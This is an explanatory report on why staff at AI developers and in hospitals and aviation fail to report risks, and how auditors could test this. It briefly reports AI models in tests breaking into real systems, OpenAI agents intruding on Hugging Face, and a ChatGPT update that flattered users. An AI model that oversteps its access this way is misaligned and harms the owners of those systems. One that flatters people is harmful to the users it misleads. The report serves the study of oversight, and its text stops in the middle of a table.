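# What deters staff from reporting AI risks internally, and how auditors can test it

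## How risks are reported inside an AI developer

Workers make an internal report when they raise a concern about a risk, an error or a breach of policy with someone inside their organisation. At an AI developer, a worker might worry that a safety test was run badly, that someone could steal a model, or that a release is coming too soon. These reports matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because outsiders can check so little of their work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for safety teams and regulators, notes that outsiders can see little of how companies use their best models internally. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count whistleblower protection among the main ways to bring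 such information out.

Some people who see a risk do not report it. What stops them, and how could someone independent of the company find out?

### Who sees a risk, and what there is to report

The people closest to a model tend to see its faults first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes some of these people. Before OpenAI updates ChatGPT, staff run automated tests of the new model's abilities and behaviour, experienced model designers talk to it at length, and other staff check for harmful answers. For the most capable models, red teams inside and outside the company also attack the system to find its weak points. Security staff see other things, such as who can access the files that make up a trained model, and product teams hear from users.

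Developers also use contractors, hired directly or through a supplier. Many of them talk to models and rate the answers, and developers use the ratings in training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through platforms for this work, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them.

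The clearest case these people might report is a flawed evaluation, meaning a test that ran in the wrong conditions or whose result is misleading. In 2026, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet, and the models being tested got into real systems, according to Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

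A worker might also report a breach of the company's safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out the dangers it will watch for and what it will do about them. In its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to share its full, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Someone who knew that only 50 had received the latest one could report a breach, even if the model was safe.

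Security weaknesses are another kind of risk. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, then used the models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For eleven months, the feedback platforms ran without the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. When the company later searched the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

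Disagreement with a release is harder to classify, since a researcher may think the model is not ready even if everyone has followed the rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong, provided the decision was well meant, well reasoned and properly debated. The policy also invites reports of insufficient safeguards and gaps in the launch process, which are the subject of many disagreements about releases. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, asks which concerns a company's whistleblowing policy explicitly covers. One possible answer is credible safety concerns that may not break any specific policy.

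### Talking to a manager, filing a report, going outside

Staff first raise most concerns in ordinary discussion. An evaluator mentions a problem to a manager or in a launch meeting, and the concern often goes no further. These conversations may leave no record. OpenAI tells staff that discussing a safety concern this way is often the best way to raise it, because judging one takes a lot of context.

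Staff make a formal internal report through a reporting channel that the company has set up, such as a hotline, a web form, a compliance officer or a board member. The company logs the report and must then respond to it.

Workers can also take a concern to a regulator or another public authority. OpenAI's policy lets staff do this without telling the company first, and lists the California Attorney General's hotline as one option. Public disclosure, such as talking to a journalist, carries the most legal risk for the worker. OpenAI warns its staff in the European Union that the law there protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time. The company also distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, but a worker may find it hard to explain a technical fault in public without revealing them.

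Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation, to someone who may be able to act on it. It partly overlaps with internal reporting. A hotline report that the company has broken its own safety framework is both, while a tip to a regulator is only whistleblowing. An engineer who tells a colleague that a chart has the wrong label is reporting an error internally, but is not whistleblowing. The distinction matters because a law written to protect whistleblowers may not cover every remark to a manager.

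The company itself may also have a duty to report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to a summary by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In practice, this duty depends on internal reporting, because the company may have nothing to file if the only employee who has seen an incident keeps quiet.

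### One report, step by step

A report passes through seven stages: noticing the problem, judging it reportable, choosing a channel, submitting the report, investigation, decision, and a reply to the person who reported. It can fail at any of them. The case below is invented, but the company events described alongside it are real.

Mara is an evaluator at a made-up AI developer. Five days before a release, she is checking the results of a test that measures whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test has 200 questions, and the company's safety framework calls for extra safeguards if the model gets half of them right. The recorded score is 66 out of 200, or 33%. Mara finds in the transcripts that the model refused to answer 80 of the questions and the scoring program counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The test plan called for a version of the model that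 does not refuse, since a determined user may find a way around refusals. On the 120 questions it did answer, the model scored 55%.

The model's real score could be anywhere from 33%, if it would have got all 80 missing questions wrong, to 73%, if it would have got them all right, so the test can no longer show that the model is under the line. It does not prove that the model is over the line either, because the missing questions may have been the hard ones.

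**Noticing.** Mara could easily have missed the problem. The summary that went to management gives only the 33%, and few people read transcripts when the headline number looks fine. Anthropic had a similar experience. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which models had reached real systems during tests. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic began its review of transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, as members of Congress pointed out in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. The Next Web described the scale of the search in the title of its article, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after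 the fact.

Mara now has to decide whether she has found a fault worth reporting or just a quirk. Someone may have chosen to count refusals as failures. A colleague tells her that the team has scored the test this way for a year, which could mean that the method is sound or that a year of results is wrong. People sometimes dismiss real problems at this stage. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had in some cases dismissed automated monitors' warnings about flawed training environments (the practice tasks on which a model learns) as false alarms. The flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

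**Choosing a channel.** Mara's manager is the obvious person to tell, but the manager signed off on the test. A company can plan for this by giving staff other people to report to. Anthropic promises that staff who suspect a breach of its framework can tell the officer who runs the policy or at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, a board member can receive it.

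If Mara worked for a supplier, the misconduct section of OpenAI's policy would ask her to go to her own employer first, unless her concern involved OpenAI's employees or was an emergency. OpenAI relies on the employer to pass the matter on "as appropriate". This adds another person who could fail to report the concern to OpenAI, and that person's firm depends on OpenAI for business.

**Submitting.** Until now, Mara could have changed her mind without consequence. Filing creates a document, whether or not it has her name on it. OpenAI says that it cannot use the metadata of its anonymous line to identify a reporter. That would give Mara limited protection, because only three people have opened those transcripts, and anyone who reads the report can guess which of them wrote it. She could leave out the details that identify her, but OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a vague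 report. If she fears retaliation, meaning harm done to her because she reported, this is a likely place for her to stop.

**Investigation.** How a company handles a report can depend on how it classifies the report. OpenAI has separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns the case after checking for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For an AI safety concern, the compliance team consults experts to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it can escalate the concern to senior leadership or a board committee. OpenAI states that the safety procedure is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

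Mara's finding could count as misconduct or as a safety concern. An intentional violation of the company's AI policies would be misconduct, whereas OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework as a safety concern. Mara doesn't know whether anybody was aware of the refusals. The lighter procedure has some appeal, because she wants the test run again and doesn't want a colleague disciplined. But the release is five days away, and a review with no deadline could easily finish after it.

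Decision-makers can hear a warning about a risk and still go ahead. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that an update to ChatGPT felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to good results from automated tests and a trial with a small number of users, and it launched the update. The new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and afterwards called the launch the wrong decision. Fear does not seem to have played any part, since the testers spoke up and the people in charge heard them. However, the warning was vague, and nobody doing the hands-on testing had named flattery as the problem.

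Mara's warning is much more specific. Her company could delay the release, or switch on the extra safeguards while it repeats the test, and either might be reasonable. It would be a failure to release the model based on the 33% figure as though nobody had questioned it.

**Reply.** Suppose the company repeats the test and fixes the scoring but doesn't tell Mara. She can't see that her report changed anything, so she may conclude that reporting leads to no action, a belief known as futility, and not report the next problem. OpenAI commits to telling people who report a safety concern when its review has ended, but warns them that the outcome may not satisfy them.

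### What an empty log means

Suppose an outsider asks Mara's company for its log of safety reports and finds no entries for the whole year. The outsider can't tell from the log whether nothing went wrong, whether staff raised their concerns in meetings and managers dealt with them there, which is how the company would like things to work, or whether people saw problems and kept quiet.

Automated records can mislead in the same way. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological filters were off on its feedback platforms for eleven months, and that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging. The review systems therefore showed nothing, and what had happened could be found only in the raw conversations. When somebody decides not to raise a concern, there may be no comparable record to check.

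Outsiders seldom see the log. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and the outcomes of reports, argues that many risks will be visible only to insiders. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe independent checks as largely confined to narrow technical questions, such as what a given model can do. They found little evidence that anyone checks how the companies govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

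Published documents are a weak guide to what staff actually do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft's framework 75% for having a strong "speak-up culture". As evidence, it quotes a sentence in which Microsoft says employees can report concerns through its existing channels, with the option of anonymity and protection from retaliation. That written promise is useful, but employees may not know about the channels or trust them.

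If one developer records forty risk reports in a year and another records none, the first may have more faults, or its staff may be more willing to report them.

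## What deters reporting in hospitals, aviation and other industries

Researchers have studied for decades why workers keep quiet, and much of that work comes from hospitals. Hospitals ask staff to file an incident report when an error harms a patient or nearly does. These reports usually describe a mistake rather than wrongdoing by the employer, so they resemble a report of Mara's scoring problem more than a tip to a regulator. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) cites an American estimate that between 50% and 96% of incidents go unreported.

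Archer and colleagues reviewed 110 studies from more than 20 countries, with at least 29,726 participants in total. They found 748 mentions of factors that made staff less likely to report. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions. The reporting process, including slow forms and a lack of anonymity, was second with 110.

The ranking depends a good deal on how one sorts the mentions. The review's nine categories split futility between two headings and time pressure between two others. Grouping the same mentions by deterrent gives a closer result:

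| Deterrent | What the mentions describe | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame or retaliation | General fear of consequences, litigation, blame, damage to a career, self-protection | 127 |
| Time pressure and workload | Heavy workload (50), time needed for the form (29), complicated process (28) | 107 |
| Futility | Little value placed on reporting (53), no feedback (26), no learning or poor response by management (19) | 98 |
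| Not knowing what to report or how | Unclear procedures, unclear definitions, lack of training | 84 |
| Social cost | Team relations (33), fear of being judged (22), damage to relationships (12) | 67 |

Many of the remaining mentions concern the incident itself, such as an error that did no harm.

Fear is still the most frequent deterrent, but these counts measure how often a deterrent came up in the research, not how many reports it stopped. Archer and colleagues call their count crude and accept that a factor may appear often only because more people have studied it. Of the 110 studies, 72 used only questionnaires. The review also excluded studies of attempts to improve reporting, which could have provided more evidence about cause and effect.

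### Fear of blame or retaliation

A person who reports a problem takes a personal risk, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Reporting their own mistake creates evidence against them, and reporting their manager's mistake annoys someone who decides their pay and promotion.

*Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses* reports a survey of 308 nurses. In it, 183 nurses (59%) agreed or strongly agreed with the statement "I am worried about disciplinary action", and 161 said they didn't want to get into trouble.

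The much larger NHS Staff Survey (2026) was answered in autumn 2025 by 751,088 people at the 206 trusts that run England's public hospitals, ambulances and community services, a response rate of 49%. Of these, 86% agreed that their organisation encourages staff to report errors, near misses and incidents, but only 59% agreed that it treats the staff involved fairly. The others didn't necessarily think the treatment unfair, since some may have had no view, but many staff evidently see that reporting is encouraged without trusting that those involved will be treated fairly. In a US survey of 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals, a similar share, 64%, gave positive answers about whether leaders treat staff fairly after mistakes and help them learn, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*.

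These questions measure what people think of their employer, not whether they have kept quiet. A survey of 251 nurses in seven Iranian hospitals, one of the studies in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, came closer to measuring silence. It found that 49% had experienced an error, but 71% had not reported it. The nurses worried about blame, demotion and financial penalties. But the same nurses described both their behaviour and the reasons for it, and the survey can't show how many would have reported errors if they had felt safe.

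Fear can also lead people to report. Archer and colleagues found 13 mentions of this, mostly involving litigation or blame, and another 12 in which fear made no difference. A nurse who expects an error to be discovered anyway might prefer to be the one who reports it.

### Futility and lack of feedback

Filing a report always takes some effort. If a worker thinks nothing will change, even a little effort is too much, and no promise of protection will alter that. One unanswered report, like Mara's, can be enough to convince a worker that reporting changes nothing.

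The NHS survey measures both this doubt and fear. It found that 71% of staff would feel secure raising a concern about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55% were confident that their organisation would address it. For concerns of any kind, 60% felt safe to speak up and 48% expected action. More staff seem to doubt that their organisation will act than doubt their own safety. All four figures were five-year lows.

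Smaller studies find the same complaint. Among the 308 nurses, 146 (47%) agreed or strongly agreed with the statement "If I report something, I never get any feedback on what action is taken". The study's text mentions only the 11.6% who strongly agreed, which makes the problem sound rare. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 31% of health workers said that lack of feedback discouraged them from reporting, and 77% had filed no incident reports in the previous year, though some of those may have had nothing to report.

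A reply can also be useless. Maternity staff interviewed for *Beyond the report* were frustrated by stock answers such as "we are recruiting". One midwife had often filled in the form's recommendations box but couldn't recall ever getting a response. A hospital that measured feedback by counting replies would include the stock answers.

### Social cost

People who report a colleague's mistake usually have to keep working with that colleague. They may lose friends, help from coworkers or a reputation for loyalty, even if no manager punishes them. Some of this is retaliation, as when colleagues deliberately exclude someone, but much of it is milder and harder for an employer to forbid.

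Of the 308 nurses, 135 (44%) thought their co-workers might be unsupportive, 142 said it was not their responsibility to report somebody else's mistakes, and 149 felt that nothing else needed to be done once they had discussed a case with the person involved. That last belief is often reasonable, because the colleague learns of the mistake and nobody is embarrassed. But the hospital can't find out whether the same mistake is happening on other wards.

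One pair of questions in the NHS survey covers what staff did rather than how they felt. Of staff who had experienced physical violence at work, 75% said that they or a colleague had reported it, compared with 55% for harassment, bullying or abuse. Violence came overwhelmingly from patients and the public, whereas 17% of all staff had experienced harassment from colleagues and 9% from managers. The social consequences of reporting a colleague or manager would explain part of the difference, though violence is also more serious and easier to recognise. The maternity interviews also suggest a social deterrent, since staff were especially reluctant to report colleagues' behaviour through a system that was not anonymous.

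### Time pressure and workload

Hospital staff put off incident reports until the end of the shift because the next patient is usually more urgent. By then they are tired and have forgotten some of the detail, and a few forget to report at all. Time pressure may also cause mistakes, so the busiest ward could have the most errors and the fewest reports.

Time was the biggest barrier to reporting in focus groups with 52 staff at an English mental health and community trust. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review that covers the study, adds that staff resented retyping information that other hospital systems already held. Workload and time pressure form one of the three main groups of barriers in *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*. In Kuwait, 30% of health workers cited long and complicated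 forms as a barrier.

Health workers are busy. Only 26% of NHS staff said that they never or rarely face unrealistic time pressures, and 47% said that they could meet all the conflicting demands on their time. It is much less clear how many reports this prevents. Lack of time is probably the easiest reason to admit to, and staff can give it in place of others. A nurse who expected a report to fix something might find ten minutes for it. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* describes an Australian survey in which more than half of doctors, and over 40% of nurses, felt that the form took too long or that the incident was too trivial to report, and a shorter form would address only the first of these reasons.

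### Not knowing what to report or where

Some people don't report a problem because they don't realise that it counts as one, and others because they can't find the right form or person. Archer and colleagues found these two barriers about equally often, with 36 mentions of unclear reporting procedures and 31 of uncertainty over what counts as an adverse event or near miss.

Even hospital staff with long training may not know what to report or how. In a survey of 120 US hospital doctors, 41% were not familiar with their institution's safety process and only 33% knew how to report an adverse event or near miss. Among 229 nurses in Jordan, 53% were confident about what counts as a medication error, and about half thought staff should report only serious errors.

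This last belief keeps near misses out of the record. Level of harm accounted for 40 of the mentions in the review by Archer and colleagues. Staff also tended not to report frequent problems because they thought everyone already knew about them. Mara's colleague reasoned similarly when he pointed out that the team had scored the test that way for a year.

Researchers can test for ignorance of what to report and where with less reliance on people's accounts of their own motives than for any other deterrent. They can ask staff where to send a report and check the answer. But ignorance can be hard to separate from fear, since a vague definition of a reportable problem gives a frightened person a good reason to decide that theirs doesn't qualify.

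### Thirty people who reported anyway

Hospital studies mostly concern errors. There is less evidence about serious wrongdoing by organisations, because people who kept quiet about it are so hard to find. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied people who spoke up instead. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower organisation, and one by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. At least 27 of the 30 people worked for the organisation they reported.

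For each case, Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews, news articles and some academic work. They recorded whether each of five deterrents had been present:

| Deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% |
| Social factors | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% |
| Distrust that action would follow | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% |
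| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 | 17–60% |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 | 7–17% |

The ranges are wide because of missing data. For retaliation, the lower figure (13 of 30, or 43%) assumes the deterrent was absent in all 12 unclear cases, and the upper figure (25 of 30, or 83%) assumes it was present in all of them. The first three ranges overlap almost completely, so the table can't show which of those deterrents is most common. Leaving out the unclear cases would put all three at around 70%. That may be too high, because journalists are more likely to write that someone was afraid than that someone was not.

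A more basic problem is that everyone in the sample reported. A deterrent strong enough to silence everyone who felt it would not appear in the table. The percentages cover only obstacles that people overcame, so they don't measure the share of workers each obstacle stops. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what they could about colleagues who stayed silent, but the information was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

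Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Someone deciding whether to speak up should be careful with these figures, because both lists favour famous cases, and a dismissal attracts more publicity than a report that a manager welcomed and acted on. Beri and Baker suspect that the same bias explains their finding that only 13% sought anonymity.

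The order in which people reported may be more useful to a company. About half of the whistleblowers took their first tip to someone inside the organisation, which gave their employer the first chance to act. At least 83% took their last tip outside. The sample exaggerates this shift because people whose company resolved their concern internally seldom become famous.

### Commercial competition

Competition could silence staff in two ways. Workers might hold back because a delay would help a rival or lose a contract, or because managers under pressure have made it clear, without saying so, that they don't want bad news now. The second reason is hard to distinguish from ordinary fear of reporting.

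There is little evidence on whether worry about the effect on the organisation deters staff from reporting. Hospital studies help little because English public hospitals don't compete to release products. In Beri and Baker's sample, this worry deterred only two people and was absent in 25 cases. It may be rare, or the people who have it may not become whistleblowers.

The Rogers Commission (1986) investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather. Their managers first backed them and then reversed the recommendation. The commission concluded that the managers did so to accommodate a major customer, NASA. Commercial pressure changed how the managers responded to the warning, but it didn't stop the engineers from giving it.

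The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) described a case closer to staff silence. Foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers declined to obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote a forceful email about the danger but never sent it. The board found that pressure to meet a deadline for building the space station had influenced managers' decisions, but Rocha said he did not send the email because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

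Both cases suggest that competition and deadlines mainly affect how managers react to warnings, and that staff may then learn not to give them. This is plausible, but two disasters can't show how often it happens, and investigators rarely examine organisations that faced the same pressure and had no accident.

### What happens when someone removes a deterrent

If fear keeps people quiet, making it safer to report should produce more reports. Aviation has tried this for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

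The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded in 1975 with a reporting programme that offered limited immunity, but pilots who reported their mistakes were confessing to the body that could suspend their licences. The following year, NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, NASA removes the details that identify the reporter. If a pilot files within ten days of accidentally breaking a rule, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspension, although it can still record the violation. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

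The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so confidential reporting with some immunity can work on a large scale. It is harder to say how much of that is due to the immunity, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, and the pilots with most to gain from filing are those who expect the FAA to find out anyway. The immunity also applies only to action by the regulator, and doesn't stop an airline from sacking a pilot it identifies some other way.

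Experiments allow a cleaner comparison than surveys and case studies because the researcher can see everyone who noticed the wrongdoing, including those who kept quiet. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, sort studies of whistleblowing into four kinds: imagined scenarios, memories of past events, staged situations and economic games. In the games, participants' choices affect how much money they take home, but their careers are not at risk.

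Wallmeier (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, used a game to test protection from retaliation. Beri and Baker cite this work as a literature review, but it is mainly a single laboratory experiment with 147 students. A "manager" could embezzle money from a third person, and an "employee" could report it. The manager then chose between investing in the employee, which could benefit both, and taking up to 30 of the employee's 100 points. Wallmeier compared four versions of the game, in which the employee had no protection, immunity, anonymity, or both immunity and anonymity. Immunity stopped the manager from taking points from anyone who had reported, and anonymity hid the report until the manager had chosen.

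| | No protection | Immunity | Anonymity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who would report real embezzlement | 72% | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Employees who would report an innocent manager | 13% | 31% | 22% | 54% |
| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| Managers who invested in the employee | 30% | 26% | 34% | 17% |

Immunity clearly increased truthful reporting. Anonymity alone seemed to help, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When reporting carried both protections, managers almost stopped stealing, which is a strong argument for protecting people who report.

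The same version also produced many false reports. Employees filed a report in 58% of rounds, although managers embezzled in only 8%, so about six in seven reports were false. The design encouraged this because any report, true or false, insured the employee's points. Real laws usually require at least a reasonable belief that something is wrong. The fall in cooperation also matters. Wallmeier's explanation is that managers had treated an employee's silence about embezzlement as a sign of loyalty, one a company is probably better off without, and they lost that sign once there was hardly any embezzlement to keep quiet about.

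Some experimental evidence also suggests that futility deters reporting. In *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), participants were willing to report misconduct when severe punishment was certain to follow, and misconduct then fell substantially. Where a reporting system was missing or went unused, misconduct spread quickly among participants. The researchers warn that companies may make matters worse if they preach zero tolerance without practising it. For an AI safety concern, the equivalent of punishment would often be repeating a test or delaying a release, and the experiment did not study responses of that kind.

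Other researchers have left the deterrents in place and added a reason to report. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that people reported more when they faced fines for staying silent, were offered rewards for reporting, or were simply told to report. The last result is encouraging because an instruction costs almost nothing and also addresses the belief that reporting is somebody else's job.

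Rewards have a more mixed record. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, a review of law and economics research, conclude that in theory rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects. One possible side effect is that payment weakens people's moral motives for reporting. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested for this in the laboratory and found that rewards increased reporting without much weakening people's other motives. They also found that the prospect of being judged by others could raise or lower reporting, depending on the circumstances.

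Real employees reacted differently to money. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked staff of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Some of them first saw examples of the penalties absent colleagues might face. In that group, 15% reported an absence without payment, and offering a reward made reporting less likely. When Fiorin guaranteed that the reports would have no consequences, the reward no longer reduced reporting, and 12% of those offered it reported. Fiorin concludes that the employees shared the government's aim of reducing absence but disliked being paid to harm their colleagues.

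## What has deterred reporting at AI developers

Nobody has counted the deterrents at AI developers the way Archer and colleagues counted them in hospitals. The evidence is a small set of company documents, accounts by named people, anonymous interviews and allegations that the companies dispute. Much of it concerns OpenAI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) collected 16 anonymous disclosures that insiders made through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concerned OpenAI and five xAI. As with internal reports, a higher count at one company may only mean that its staff are more willing to talk.

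### Money and confidentiality agreements

In May 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign unusually broad contracts with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids the signer to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, and according to The Information it has since dropped the policy.

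Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and declined to sign. According to AIWI, this put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Kokotajlo is a named source, and OpenAI's apology supports the main part of his account. AIWI also repeats a claim from the online forum LessWrong that the terms had bound more than 500 former employees for life, but that number is harder to check.

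The contracts restricted public criticism by departing employees. They did not stop current employees from telling a manager about a faulty test, and some staff may have learned of the terms only as they were leaving. Any effect on internal reports was therefore indirect. Employees who knew about the clause knew that if the company ignored a report, speaking about it after leaving could cost them a great deal of money. Managers had less reason to fear that an ignored report would become public.

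OpenAI's promise not to enforce the clause may not have completely removed the deterrent. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage people even when the company would probably lose. The promise also did nothing to stop other developers from proposing similar terms.

A few weeks after the news broke, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind, and the other six signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues" (quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*). They also argued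 that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal activity, but no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

The signatories asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That didn't fully answer the request, because a company can promise anonymity on a hotline without giving staff a way to verify it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* later noted that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

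That September, William Saunders, one of the named signatories, told the US Senate he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that AI developers would make responsible decisions on their own (Saunders, 2024). Other staff may leave quietly for the same reason, and the company then loses people who might have reported the next problem.

### Not knowing the channel, or not trusting it

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers, including contractors. Its *AI Companies* reports that a large share of them did not know of, or did not understand, their company's internal whistleblowing system. Some suspected a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

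A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. If so, an employee could attract suspicion just by learning how to report.

These interviews are weak evidence of how common such beliefs are. AIWI doesn't publish the number of people it interviewed, so readers can't tell how many people "a large share" represents. People who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and AIWI was using the results to campaign for more openness. The remark about subtle consequences is a prediction, and the person who made it may never have filed a report. Still, the interviews show that some insiders held these beliefs, which match the ignorance and sense of futility found in hospitals.

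AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The survey covers what stops people from speaking up and includes trivia questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It may reach people who would never risk an interview. However, employees choose whether to take part and can skip any question, including the one about where they work.

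Some employees seem to have avoided raising concerns publicly because they wanted to keep their influence inside the company. Staff of the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report commissioned by the US State Department. One of the report's authors told Perrigo (2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*) that many of those who privately shared concerns thought they would probably lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. This account is anonymous and second-hand, but the reasoning is plausible. A safety researcher might let one bad decision pass to have a say over the next, more dangerous model. The same reasoning could discourage a formal internal report, though the employees were talking about going public.

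Staff can also lack a safe way to share what they know, even during an investigation. In March 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejoined its board after an investigation into the events that had led directors to dismiss him. According to Transformer, The Washington Post reported that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially.

*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews by University of Manchester researchers with engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily name problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. The study did not focus on frontier developers, so it offers little evidence of how they compare with other employers.

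### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why.

All three had argued for more caution. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni wanted developers to avoid designs that would let a model reason without writing its reasoning where people can read it. He discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He had complained internally that METR might not get enough access. Wang had signed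 a letter calling for slower AI development.

On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Greenblatt. About a week later, the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

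Their accounts of the individual reasons come from the Journal and from NPR, in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
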